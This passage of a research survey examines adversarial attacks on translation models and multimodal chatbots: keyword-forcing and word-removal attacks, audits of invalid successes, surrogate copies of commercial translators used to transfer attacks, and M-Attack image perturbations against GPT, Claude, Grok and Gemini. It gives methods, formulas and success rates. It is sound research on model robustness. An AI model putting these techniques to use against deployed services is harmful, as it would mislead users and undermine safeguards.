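The paper that proves the theorem leaves targets longer than one token to later work. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) studies these longer targets, using gibberish prompts to force whole texts. It starts from the hypotheses that longer texts are harder to force and that models are easier to guide towards text that is natural to them. It uses random strings of tokens as an extreme test of the second hypothesis.

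### Meaningful sentences and ordinary requests

Most strings of tokens are gibberish, so Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, restrict the question to sentences that a person could have spoken and would understand. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, which can include paraphrases that share no words. They argue mathematically that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with only a small probability, and that under further conditions it can do so almost certainly.

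This has little bearing on keywords, because a model can express a meaning without using a particular word, and it can use the word in a sentence that means something else. Bhargava and colleagues also object that the restriction excludes strange inputs. That is a serious limitation here, because attackers use inputs nobody would say, such as "FbeminisMin" and "cops cops respiratory infection".

More recently, in *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary requests control a model. They distinguish between outputs a model can reach from one starting text and outputs it can reach from nearly all starting texts. They asked three small models for stories with a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal.

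Without examples in the request, none of the models could cover the whole formality scale from at least 90% of the starting texts within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale, up to the largest tested, which has 14 billion parameters. After a single request, that model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

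An "uncontrollable" model in this sense may still be easy to attack. The researchers checked by hand that some input could produce each level of formality they requested, and their statistical guarantee covers only the kind of request they sampled. Attackers look for unusual inputs, which a sample of polite requests would almost never contain. *GenCtrl* also measures properties such as formality and length, not the presence of a chosen word. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose using the same theory for the opposite purpose, with a controller that monitors a model as it generates and corrects its behaviour.

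### Two results that seem to conflict

Two groups that attacked translation models chose their target words by rank, where a word of rank n is the model's nth most likely word at some position in the translation. In the replacement attacks of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the success rate at rank 100 was less than a tenth of the rate at rank 2. But in French, the success rate of Sadrizadeh and colleagues rose with rank. The table gives their results and those of Seq2Sick on the same task. The last column shows the similarity between the old and new input for Sadrizadeh and colleagues' method in French.

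| Rank of target | French: new method | French: Seq2Sick | German: new method | German: Seq2Sick | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 76.13% | 69.26% | 78.60% | 68.66% | 0.91 |
| 10th | 80.84% | 63.93% | 75.25% | 61.71% | 0.87 |
| 100th | 85.50% | 61.87% | 80.83% | 62.58% | 0.84 |

The nine-point rise in French is too large to be chance, since each test used about 1,000 sentences. But in German the rate fell and then recovered, and Seq2Sick did worse at rank 100 than at rank 2 in both languages. So the table doesn't support a general rule that unlikely words are easier to force.

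The Seq2Sick columns help narrow down the explanation. Both methods could replace whole tokens and succeeded if the keyword appeared anywhere in the translation, whatever happened to the rest of it. Seq2Sick's success rate at rank 100 was only about 10% lower than at rank 2 under these rules, but more than 90% lower under the rules of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Most of the conflict therefore probably comes from the rules and the translators, while the difference between Seq2Sick's small fall and the other method's rise comes from the search method.

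Ebrahimi and colleagues had to replace one given word, whereas Sadrizadeh and colleagues could choose the position. They took the word of the chosen rank from the position where it trailed the leading word least. Rank is a poor measure of how far a word trails. Suppose that at one position the leading word has a probability of 90% and the hundredth has 0.001%, while at another the leading word has 5% and the hundredth has 0.1%. The gap between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is 11.4 at the first position and only 3.9 at the second. An attacker who can choose the position will pick one where no word has a high probability, because the hundredth word may not be far behind there. Sadrizadeh and colleagues saw success drop when the position was fixed, but that was for rank 2, so the size of the effect at rank 100 is unknown.

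A keyword's likelihood in the original translation hardly matters when an attacker can replace whole source words, because the attacker can simply insert a word whose translation is the keyword or something close to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues could only misspell source words, not swap them for other words that the model knew. To get "throwaway", a word of rank 100, their attack had to turn "Wettbewerb" (competition) into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt".

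This might also explain why Sadrizadeh and colleagues placed "guerre" (war) in 99.29% of French translations but the model's second choice in only 76.13%. "Guerre" was presumably unlikely in most of those sentences, but it has an obvious English source word. A second choice could be a preposition or a fragment of a word, which no single source word reliably produces. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't break down their targets by type, so this is a guess.

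**Damage to the rest of the translation.** Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the other words mostly survived. Unlikely words took more edits, and more edits do more damage. The attacks of Sadrizadeh and colleagues also did more damage at higher ranks. Between rank 2 and rank 100, the average relative fall in BLEU grew from 17% to 23% in French and from 20% to 27% in German. A similar rule would have disqualified some of their successes at rank 100, but this increase seems too small to cause a tenfold drop by itself.

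When an attack failed, Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran it again up to twice, with a weaker penalty on changes to the input. This let the search make larger changes to reach harder targets, which is consistent with the fall in similarity from 0.91 to 0.84. But the retries don't explain why success rose, because attacks on second choices got the same retries. Larger changes also don't guarantee more successes, since Seq2Sick's similarity in French fell further, from 0.92 to 0.83, while its success rate went down.

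Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time on the same translator, so their relative importance is uncertain. Most plausibly, a keyword's likelihood matters a great deal when the attacker has to replace a given word by misspelling the source while keeping everything else intact, and much less when the attacker can swap whole words and let the keyword appear anywhere.

### What the theory leaves out

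The reachability setting is easier than a keyword attack in some ways and harder in others. The attacker can add any prefix, even one that looks strange or contains the target word. A keyword attack has to keep the input nearly the same, which leaves far fewer options. With Falcon's vocabulary, replacing any two tokens in a 27-token sentence gives about $10^{12}$ possible inputs, while there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prefixes.

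However, Bhargava and colleagues require the target to be the next token, while a keyword can appear anywhere in the output. Chatbots often use random sampling, which picks each word at random according to the words' probabilities. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) points out that if no prompt can produce a text under greedy decoding, no prompt can give it a probability above 50% under random sampling. A text's probability can exceed 50% only if every token in it has a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, and greedy decoding would then choose each of those tokens.

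But this limit applies to one exact text, and many texts can contain the same keyword. Suppose that at each of two positions, a keyword has a 40% chance and another word has a 60% chance. Greedy decoding never produces the keyword, while random sampling produces it at least once 64% of the time.

Finally, the theory counts a token as reachable even if the model follows it with nonsense. For a keyword attack, the relevant set would contain only outputs that include the keyword, otherwise stay close to the original output, and can be produced with at most a fixed number of edits to the input. None of these papers measures that set.

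## Audits of what counts as a success

Wu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* that the published success rates of keyword attacks are far too high because they include invalid successes, where the model has only translated the altered input correctly. For example, the easiest way to get the Chinese word for "sleeping" into a translation is to write "sleeping" into the English source. The translation is then correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

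Attacks that remove a word have the same problem. If the attacker deletes "working" from the source, a good translator will leave out the Chinese for "working".

Both kinds of test assume that the altered sentence means the same as the original, which Wu and colleagues call the label-preserving assumption. If it does, a correct translation of the original is also correct for the altered sentence, and a planted or missing word must be the model's mistake. The assumption is fairly safe for photographs, because faint noise doesn't change what they show, but replacing a single word can turn a sentence about working into one about sleeping.

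### An audit with a dictionary

To find out how often the assumption fails, Wu and colleagues attacked a transformer on 1,418 English-Chinese sentence pairs from WMT20, a news translation benchmark. Each attack targeted one keyword. They checked the successes against *Chinese-English Translation Lexicon Version 3.0* (Huang and Graff, 2002), which gives English equivalents for 54,170 Chinese words. An insertion was invalid if the altered source contained an English equivalent of the keyword and the original source contained none. A removal was invalid if the original source contained an equivalent and the altered source contained none.

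The audit covered Seq2Sick and three other methods. One replaces 30% of the tokens at random, and another is a white-box version of TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms. The third is Targeted Flips, the word replacement attack of Wallace and colleagues, which the audit scored only on whether the old word disappeared. The last column of the table multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that were valid.

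| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid share of successes | Valid successes, share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33% |
| Insert a word | TextFooler | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 15% |

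Seq2Sick's success rate falls from 59% to 33% when the invalid cases are excluded. TextFooler inserted the keyword in only about 12 sentences, and random replacement never did.

The removal figures are worse. Random replacement was counted as successful more often than the gradient-based Targeted Flips. Random replacement's invalid successes make up about 35% of all sentences, close to the 30% of tokens it replaced. That is roughly what one would expect if it often overwrote the source word by chance.

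### What the dictionary can get wrong

A word list misses source words that justify the keyword but aren't listed as its equivalents. In Cheng and colleagues' summaries, the attack produced "police arrest" by writing "detectives" and "apprehended" into the article. If a similar edit produced the Chinese word for "police", the check would catch it only if that word's entry included "detectives". The list also dates from 2002, so it lacks newer words, and Huang and Graff left out several hundred known words that they couldn't translate reliably.

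The check can also reject attacks that caused real errors. Suppose an attacker replaces "working" with "toiling", and the Chinese word for work disappears from the translation. The model may well have made a mistake, but the check marks the success invalid if "toiling" isn't in the entry.

An audit that checks only the missing word can also wrongly dismiss a replacement attack as invalid. Suppose "policeman helps protesters" becomes "policeman greets protesters" and the German says that he arrests them. The loss of "hilft" (helps) is correct, but "verhaftet" (arrests) is still wrong. The 67.71% for Targeted Flips may therefore underrate an attack that was designed to insert a word as well as remove one.

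Wu and colleagues don't report checking the dictionary's results against human judgments, so the size of these errors is unknown. The 44.22% is best read as a rough estimate, though it would have to be very far off for the problem to be minor.

### The checks in the Seq2Sick paper

Cheng and colleagues tested whether their altered inputs kept the original meaning by running 500 sentences from DUC2003 through an online sentiment classifier. The attack changed the sentiment of only 11 sentences (2.2%).

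Sentiment is a weak proxy for meaning, because a news sentence can keep its sentiment even when its subject, verb and object all change. For example, changing "north korea" to "north detectives" replaces a country with police officers, but it is unlikely to make a classifier rate the sentence as more positive or negative.

They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

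| Input | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| Non-overlapping attack | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| One keyword | 159.54 | 199.01 |
| Two keywords | 352.12 | 384.80 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their examples keep the original syntactic structure. That is hard to reconcile with their results for two keywords, where perplexity more than tripled on both datasets. They don't report perplexity for three keywords.

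Even the rise in perplexity for one keyword is larger than it looks, because perplexity is averaged over the whole sentence and the attack changed only about two words in 35. For a 35-word sentence, a rise from 102 to 160 means that the language model assigns the text a probability several million times lower. Low perplexity wouldn't have shown that the attack preserved the meaning either, since "policeman arrests protesters" is fluent but means something different from the original.

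### What human readers say

Researchers who attack text classifiers have the same problem, and some have asked people to judge the edited text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and another synonym-swapping attack. One of TextFooler's edits changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which seems correct for the edited text.

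Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 they consider necessary. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

They also criticise earlier studies for asking people only how "similar" two sentences are, because readers may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, regardless of what those words mean. The same criticism applies to comparing inputs with BLEU, as Cheng and colleagues did.

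More recent attacks on classifiers haven't done better. Human judges found that only 11% of the altered texts in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) kept their meaning. For the attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), the figure was 7%, while 63% of the texts had changed in meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks, which probably forced heavier edits. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla language models, still relies on an automatic similarity score and warns that the score can be too high for very short texts.

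*Vision-fused Attack* includes a translation study in which 105 people judged whether changes to source texts affected their understanding, then compared the texts they had selected with the originals. The method that did best on the first task did worse on the second, because its edits were grammatical but changed the meaning. Checking only whether people can understand a sentence will therefore miss some invalid successes.

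### Earlier safeguards

Some researchers had tried to prevent invalid successes before the 2024 audit. Michel and colleagues, who score the source and the translation separately, measure the damage to the translation as a relative fall in quality:

$$d = \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}$$

Here $y$ is a human reference translation, $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ are the model's translations before and after the attack, and $s$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1. $d$ is zero if the translation improves. They add $d$ to the similarity between the old and new source sentences. A total above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

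Suppose the translation's score falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, so that $d$ is 0.5. If the source similarity is 0.8, the two sum to 1.3 and the attack has exposed a weakness. If the source similarity is 0.4, the sum is 0.9, and the translation may be worse mainly because the source is.

Michel and colleagues tested this on attacks that replaced three words. On a French-English LSTM, an attack free to use any words scored 74.3 for source similarity and 25.6 for damage to the translation, each on a scale of 0 to 100. The total of 99.9 is just below the threshold of 100, so on average the attack harmed the source about as much as the translation. Restricting the attack to words with similar embeddings lowered the total to 92.8. Misspellings made by swapping letters inside a word scored 110.2 on this model. They were the only attack that consistently exceeded 100 across the models and languages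 tested.

The result depends on the similarity score. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares character sequences, because it agreed better with human ratings than BLEU did. On the French sentences, chrF had a correlation of 0.586 with those ratings, against 0.415 for BLEU. The chrF correlation is still only moderate, and the score would drop very little for a change like "nacht" to "nackt".

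Ebrahimi and colleagues banned edits that form real words, which rules out many cases where the model correctly translates a new word. The ban still allows edits that misspell the original word. A reader can probably still recognise "Afuiguste" as a name, so a translation model ought to handle it. But nobody could recover "Wettbewerb" (competition) from "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", so a translation that no longer mentions competition should hardly count as a model error. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave it to later work to determine which edits harm readability least.

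### A test in which the source word stays

Wu and colleagues solve this by forbidding any change to the source word under attack. The attacker picks an English word that the model translates correctly, such as "working", and may edit only the other words. The attack succeeds if the Chinese translation no longer contains any of the dictionary's translations of "working".

The test has to cover every translation because the surrounding words can change a word's sense. "Working" might be 工作 in a sentence about a job and 作用 in one about how something functions. If the edits change the first sense to the second, a correct translation would no longer contain 工作, so an attack counts as a success only if it removes both. The test could still wrongly count a success if the edits change the word to a sense that isn't in the dictionary.

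Wu and colleagues also require the altered sentence to be fluent and meaningful, since a word surrounded by gibberish may have no correct translation. The test doesn't need human translations of whole sentences, so it is easy to run on a large scale.

They designed an attack for this test, called TWGA (Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack). It keeps a table of scores $P$, with a row for each position in the source sentence and a column for each token in the vocabulary. At the start, only the original tokens have nonzero scores. The method adds random noise $g$ and turns each row into probabilities:

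$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \frac{e^{(P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{(P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau}}$$

A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. Because the probabilities vary smoothly with $P$, gradients can adjust the whole table. The random noise lets the same table produce many different sentences.

The main loss resembles the keyword loss in reverse. If $H$ contains the tokens in all the forbidden translations, the loss at each output position is

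$$\sum_{h \in H} \max\left\{0,\ z^{(h)} - \max_{k \notin H} z^{(k)} + \mu\right\}$$

where $z$ is a logit and $\mu$ is a safety margin. If a forbidden token has a logit of 7, the best permitted token has 5 and $\mu$ is 1, the loss is 3. It reaches zero when the forbidden token trails by at least 1. The keyword loss takes the minimum over positions because a planted word needs to win only once, but TWGA adds up the loss over all positions because a removed word must lose everywhere.

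TWGA uses two language models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, to penalise unnatural text. It never changes the protected word. After optimising the table, it draws up to 100 candidate sentences and stops at the first successful one.

### Results of the stricter test

The test used two translators, an LSTM and a transformer, both trained on 31 million sentence pairs. Each was tested on about 2,300 combinations of a sentence and a protected word, and the sentences averaged 36 tokens.

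| Attack | LSTM: success | LSTM: tokens edited | Transformer: success | Transformer: tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 32.00% | 10.60% | 32.05% |
| TextFooler | 45.05% | 7.09% | 32.79% | 7.82% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 5.31% | 34.47% | 6.85% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed to remove a word | 57.68% | 14.21% | 47.19% | 14.62% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 12.15% | 72.91% | 12.15% |

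TWGA edited four or five other tokens and, in roughly three-quarters of cases, made the translator omit a word that was still in the source. Random replacement had removed words from over half the sentences in the audit, but it succeeded in only 10.60% of cases here on the same transformer.

Targeted Flips did better here than the audit suggests. Only 15% of the audited sentences had a valid success, but the attack reached 34% when it wasn't allowed to change the source word. The tests used different target words and sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attack that can't change the source word may find another way to succeed, so subtracting invalid successes afterwards can underestimate the attack's ability. Seq2Sick's 33% for insertions might be too low for the same reason.

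It is less clear whether TWGA's sentences were meaningful. Wu and colleagues had people rate the altered versions of 100 sentences that every method except random replacement had attacked successfully. The raters judged 34% of TWGA's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues emphasise that 94% were not meaningless, but their definition of success requires a fluent and meaningful sentence. If only the top rating counts as meaningful, about two-thirds of these successes don't meet that definition. TWGA still had the best ratings, although its lead over TextFooler was only four sentences.

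The success rate also depends on the text. On a much larger set of 53,834 examples from web pages, TWGA succeeded against the transformer 57.87% of the time. Those sentences averaged 23 tokens, which gives an attacker fewer words to change. That may explain the rate, but Wu and colleagues don't test it.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, protected a whole sentence instead of a word. They inserted one token between an ordinary sentence and a second one, such as "I planted the bomb", to make the model leave the second out of its translation. The second sentence stays in the source, so its omission can be shown to be an error without a dictionary. The attack's average success rate over five such sentences was 76% on an English-French Marian model and 50% on an English-German one.

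An attack counted as a success if the translation was within five tokens of the original. That is too lenient for "it's all fake", whose French translation might fit within five tokens. The longest sentence, which reveals a password and asks the reader not to share it, is a better test. The French model dropped it 58% of the time and the German model 14%.

### Forced insertion is still little measured

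TWGA and NMT-Obfuscator both test whether a word is removed from the output, while a keyword attack has to insert one. An equally strict rule for insertion is harder to write because it must exclude every source word that could justify the keyword, which requires a complete list of such words. For removal, it is enough to check that "working" is still in the source.

Wallace and colleagues came closest to auditing what counts as a success. Their attack tried to change a word in a German translation to its antonym, and they barred it from adding the antonym or any of its listed synonyms to the English source. Under this ban, it succeeded on 77.0% to 87.5% of 200 sentences, depending on the model, and changed 10% to 13% of the tokens. The models were surrogates they had trained to imitate commercial translators.

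Those high rates suggest that many forced insertions are real. But the ban depends on the synonym lists, so a related word like "detectives" could get past it. The altered sentence also did not have to keep its meaning or even make sense. Antonyms may also be easier to insert than unrelated words because they tend to appear in the same contexts.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues' 2023 attack put "guerre" (war) into nearly every French translation, but they didn't ban it from inserting "war" into the source sentence. They checked the altered sentences only with a similarity score, which could easily stay high after one word of a 27-word sentence was replaced with "war". The result therefore doesn't show how often the translator made a mistake, since "guerre" is the correct translation of an inserted "war".

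Even under a perfect ban on source words, the "programme de sauvetage" example would count as a valid success, although the translation was acceptable.

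## Tests on deployed translation services and image-reading models

Companies that run translation services and chatbots rarely release their models' weights, so an attacker can't compute gradients on them. Instead, the attacker can craft an input on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available, and submit it to the real service.

Attacks transfer more often when the surrogate more closely resembles the target. Wallace and colleagues trained two translators on separate halves of a collection of TED talks, and 11.5% of the attacks crafted on one also worked on the other. When the surrogate was trained on the target's own translations, the rate was 38%.

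### Copies of three translation services

To attack Google Translate, Bing and Systran, Wallace and colleagues first made a copy of each. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to each service, collected the German translations and trained a new model on the pairs. They needed only the translations that any user can see, and estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

The copies were about as good as the originals, scoring within 0.6 points of them on a standard news test (measured in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100), and tended to use the same words. In a laboratory version, a copy with a different design and different training sentences matched its target's translations slightly better than a second translator trained on the target's own data (63.2 against 62.1 BLEU). An attacker therefore doesn't need to know how a company built its model.

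Wallace and colleagues used these copies as surrogates, trying to make them replace a German word in the translation with its antonym. When an English sentence succeeded on a copy, they submitted it to the real service.

| Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Successes that transferred | Success on the service, share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
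| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |

The last column is the success rate on the copy multiplied by the transfer rate. This works out to nearly 40 of the 200 sentences for Google, 19 for Bing and 35 for Systran. These rates are far below those on the copies, but the lower rates offer limited protection because an attacker can test each candidate on the public service and keep the ones that work.

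A copy that matches its service more closely doesn't necessarily produce attacks that transfer better. The Bing copy's translations overlapped more with Bing's than the Google copy's did with Google's (67.7 against 65.6 BLEU), but the Bing copy's attacks transferred about half as often.

In one example, Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" When Wallace and colleagues changed "100°F" to "102°F", the German gave the temperature as 22°C and kept every other word the same. The correct figure is about 39°C, so the translation described dangerous heat as mild weather. Nothing in the edited English justifies 22°C, so this is an error even by the strict standards of the audits. However, Wallace and colleagues chose the sentences for their printed examples by hand, and their success rates don't measure how much of the rest of each translation was preserved.

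To test whether the copies helped, Wallace and colleagues also crafted attacks on an ordinary translator trained on public data. These transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They are probably comparing it with the 17.5% they report for another attack, since 8.8% is only 40% of the 22.0% rate for word flips.

The other attack starts with an English sentence whose translation is a threat or an insult, and scrambles as much of the English as it can without changing the copy's German translation. One garbled input made Google output the German for "I will bomb the country". The search could scramble 88% to 91% of the sentences, depending on the copy, and 11% to 17.5% of the results transferred to the deployed services. On average, it changed only 29% to 37% of the tokens, so the services still received most of the original sentence.

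Making a service leave words out was much easier. Wallace and colleagues found a phrase that made Bing omit both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences, including one where the missing text was a secret code.

All these attacks date from April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies. The companies have had more than six years to change their models, so the rates are not a guide to today's services. The tests of commercial image-reading models are much more recent.

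### Matching a picture instead of forcing words

Show-and-Fool made a captioner output chosen words by raising their logits, which commercial chatbots don't expose. An attacker could raise the same words' logits on a surrogate model, but those also depend on how the surrogate phrases its descriptions, and the target chatbot may phrase them quite differently. Both models still have to recognise the same objects in the picture, so an attack on object recognition has a better chance of transferring than one on phrasing.

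Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, note that forcing an exact description is intractable when the model is hidden. Their method, M-Attack, replaces the wanted description with a target picture that fits it. The search then adds noise $\delta$ to a photograph $X$ so that surrogate image encoders give it an embedding close to that of the target picture $X_{\text{tar}}$:

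$$\max_\delta \ \cos\big(f(X+\delta),\ f(X_{\text{tar}})\big) \quad \text{with no colour value changed by more than } \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is an encoder, and the cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. In an earlier attack, AttackVLM, matching a picture to a picture worked better than matching a picture to a text.

As a result, an attacker who wants "dog" in a description can only pick a picture of a dog and hope the model mentions it. The model may write "puppy" instead, or describe the sofa the dog is lying on. The formula also has no term for keeping the content of the original photograph.

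A close match on the surrogates doesn't guarantee transfer. When Li and colleagues compared the whole photograph with the whole target, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. The noise had apparently adapted to peculiarities of the surrogates. M-Attack compares a different random crop of the photograph with the target at each step, so many parts of the photograph have to carry recognisable details. It also uses three surrogates at once to favour features that different models share.

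When AttackVLM, an earlier attack, failed against commercial models, 6% of GPT-4o's answers and 45% of Gemini 2.0's used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack's noise lacked clear content.

### What the keyword matching rate measures

Li and colleagues also introduced the keyword matching rate, which measures how much of the target picture's content appears in the commercial model's description of the altered photograph. They labelled each target picture by hand with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake" for a photograph of a child eating cake. Another language model, used as a judge, reads the description and lists the keywords it finds.

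The rate is the share of altered photographs whose descriptions match enough keywords. Li and colleagues report it at three thresholds of at least one keyword, more than half, and all. For the picture of the child, the thresholds are one, two and three keywords.

This criterion is looser than the keyword goal for captioners and translators because the judge is told to accept words with similar meanings, such as "chew" for "bite". The search also never uses the keywords, which describe the target picture. A description matches them only if the model has picked up that picture's content. Li and colleagues checked 20% of the judge's decisions by hand.

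Some matches are probably coincidences, for example when the original photograph and the target both show a person. AttackVLM almost never works on commercial models, so its results give a rough estimate of how many. In Li and colleagues' tests, 4% to 9% of the models' descriptions of AttackVLM images matched at least one keyword. In the 2026 tests of M-Attack's successor, the range was 11% to 18%, perhaps because newer models write longer descriptions or the newer judge accepts looser matches. At the strictest threshold, AttackVLM scored 0% or 1% in both studies, so coincidences barely affect results at that threshold.

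The overall success rate in these papers' abstracts is measured differently. The commercial model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a judge rates how similar the descriptions are from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.3. Under the judge's instructions, a rating of 0.3 to 0.5 means that the texts share a general theme but give different descriptions, so an attack can succeed even if the model doesn't name the target picture's subject.

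Li and colleagues show how much the threshold matters in a test on 1,000 photographs. The table gives M-Attack's success rate at different thresholds.

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | 76% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 2% | 0.5% |

Under the instructions, a rating of 0.5 or higher means that the descriptions have the same subject. With 0.5 as the threshold for success, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o in three-fifths of cases instead of nearly nine-tenths.

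### M-Attack and M-Attack-V2

In the main test on 100 photographs, M-Attack had an overall success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. On GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched over half and 13% matched all of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from two successive steps of M-Attack's search were almost unrelated, even when the two crops overlapped heavily, so each step did little to build on the last. This happens partly because the encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of squares, and moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square.

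M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step. If the gradient from one crop has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With four crops and a correlation of 0.1, for example, the bound is about a third of $\sigma^2$. More crops shrink the first term but not the second, so the benefit levels off. The new method also crops the target picture less heavily, because a crop can cut out the object that the attacker wants the model to recognize. Instead, it adds a few other pictures with similar content as extra targets.

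The table compares M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of photographs and targets. Each cell gives their rates in that order.

| Model | At least one keyword | Over half | All keywords | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% → 69% | 34% → 50% | 10% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46% → 70% | 30% → 48% | 6% → 16% | 40% → 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34% → 78% | 12% → 57% | 2% → 18% | 24% → 76% |
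| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% → 99% | 71% → 88% | 30% → 48% | 85% → 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% → 95% | 77% → 83% | 40% → 47% | 95% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% → 96% | 74% → 79% | 33% → 35% | 88% → 95% |

M-Attack-V2 has the higher overall success rate on every model, but its rate is much lower when the description must match every keyword. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described something related to the target in 97% of cases but matched every keyword in only 48%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures are 60% and 20%. An attacker who needs the description to include several particular things should therefore expect to fail more often than not, even on the easiest of these models to attack.

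The attack can succeed more often than the reported 60% against the two GPT-6 models in the paper's abstract. When Zhao and colleagues added two surrogates of other types to the image encoders they had been using, the success rate rose to 73% on Astra and 75% on Sol, and the share of descriptions that matched every keyword rose to 29% and 28%, respectively.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 95% on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge also changed over this period, but a more lenient or stricter judge would have moved both companies' figures in the same direction. It is unclear why either company's figures changed.

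Extra reasoning gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and in 98% against o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. In one case, o3 zoomed in on an area it had flagged as uncertain, but its final answer was still close to the target picture. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place in text, after the same kind of vision component has misread the picture.

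The attack also works when the starting image is a chest X-ray rather than an everyday photograph. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on Claude 3.7 in 83% of cases, compared with 31% for M-Attack. The target images were still the same general photographs, so the tests don't show that an attacker could plant a false diagnosis.

### How visible the noise is

The main results are for changes of up to 16 steps out of 255 in each colour value, twice the limit Cao and colleagues used when they planted false answers about pictures. With a limit of 8, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell to 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 51% on Sol but stayed at 98% on Grok 4.7. With a limit of 4, it was 13% on Astra and 20% on Sol.

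Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort 50 pictures, half of them altered, into "clean" and "perturbed". At the limit of 16, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures and only 2% of the clean ones. They could clearly see something in many of the altered pictures, though the paper emphasises the 58% they didn't flag. At the limit of 8, they flagged about 27% of the altered pictures and 7% of the clean ones. People who aren't looking for noise would presumably notice it less often.

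In a second study, each participant saw 40 altered pictures and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures, 30% of the M-Attack pictures, and a higher share of the pictures from other methods. Because the average across methods was bound to be 50%, these percentages only rank the methods and don't measure how often people would notice the changes.

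### How stable the success rates are

Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2's results on the same models in several places, and the results vary a good deal even though the settings seem to be the same. The table's second column gives the figures from their other tests on 100 pairs.

| Model | M-Attack-V2, main test | M-Attack-V2, other tests | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
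| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 68–69% | 53% | 28% |
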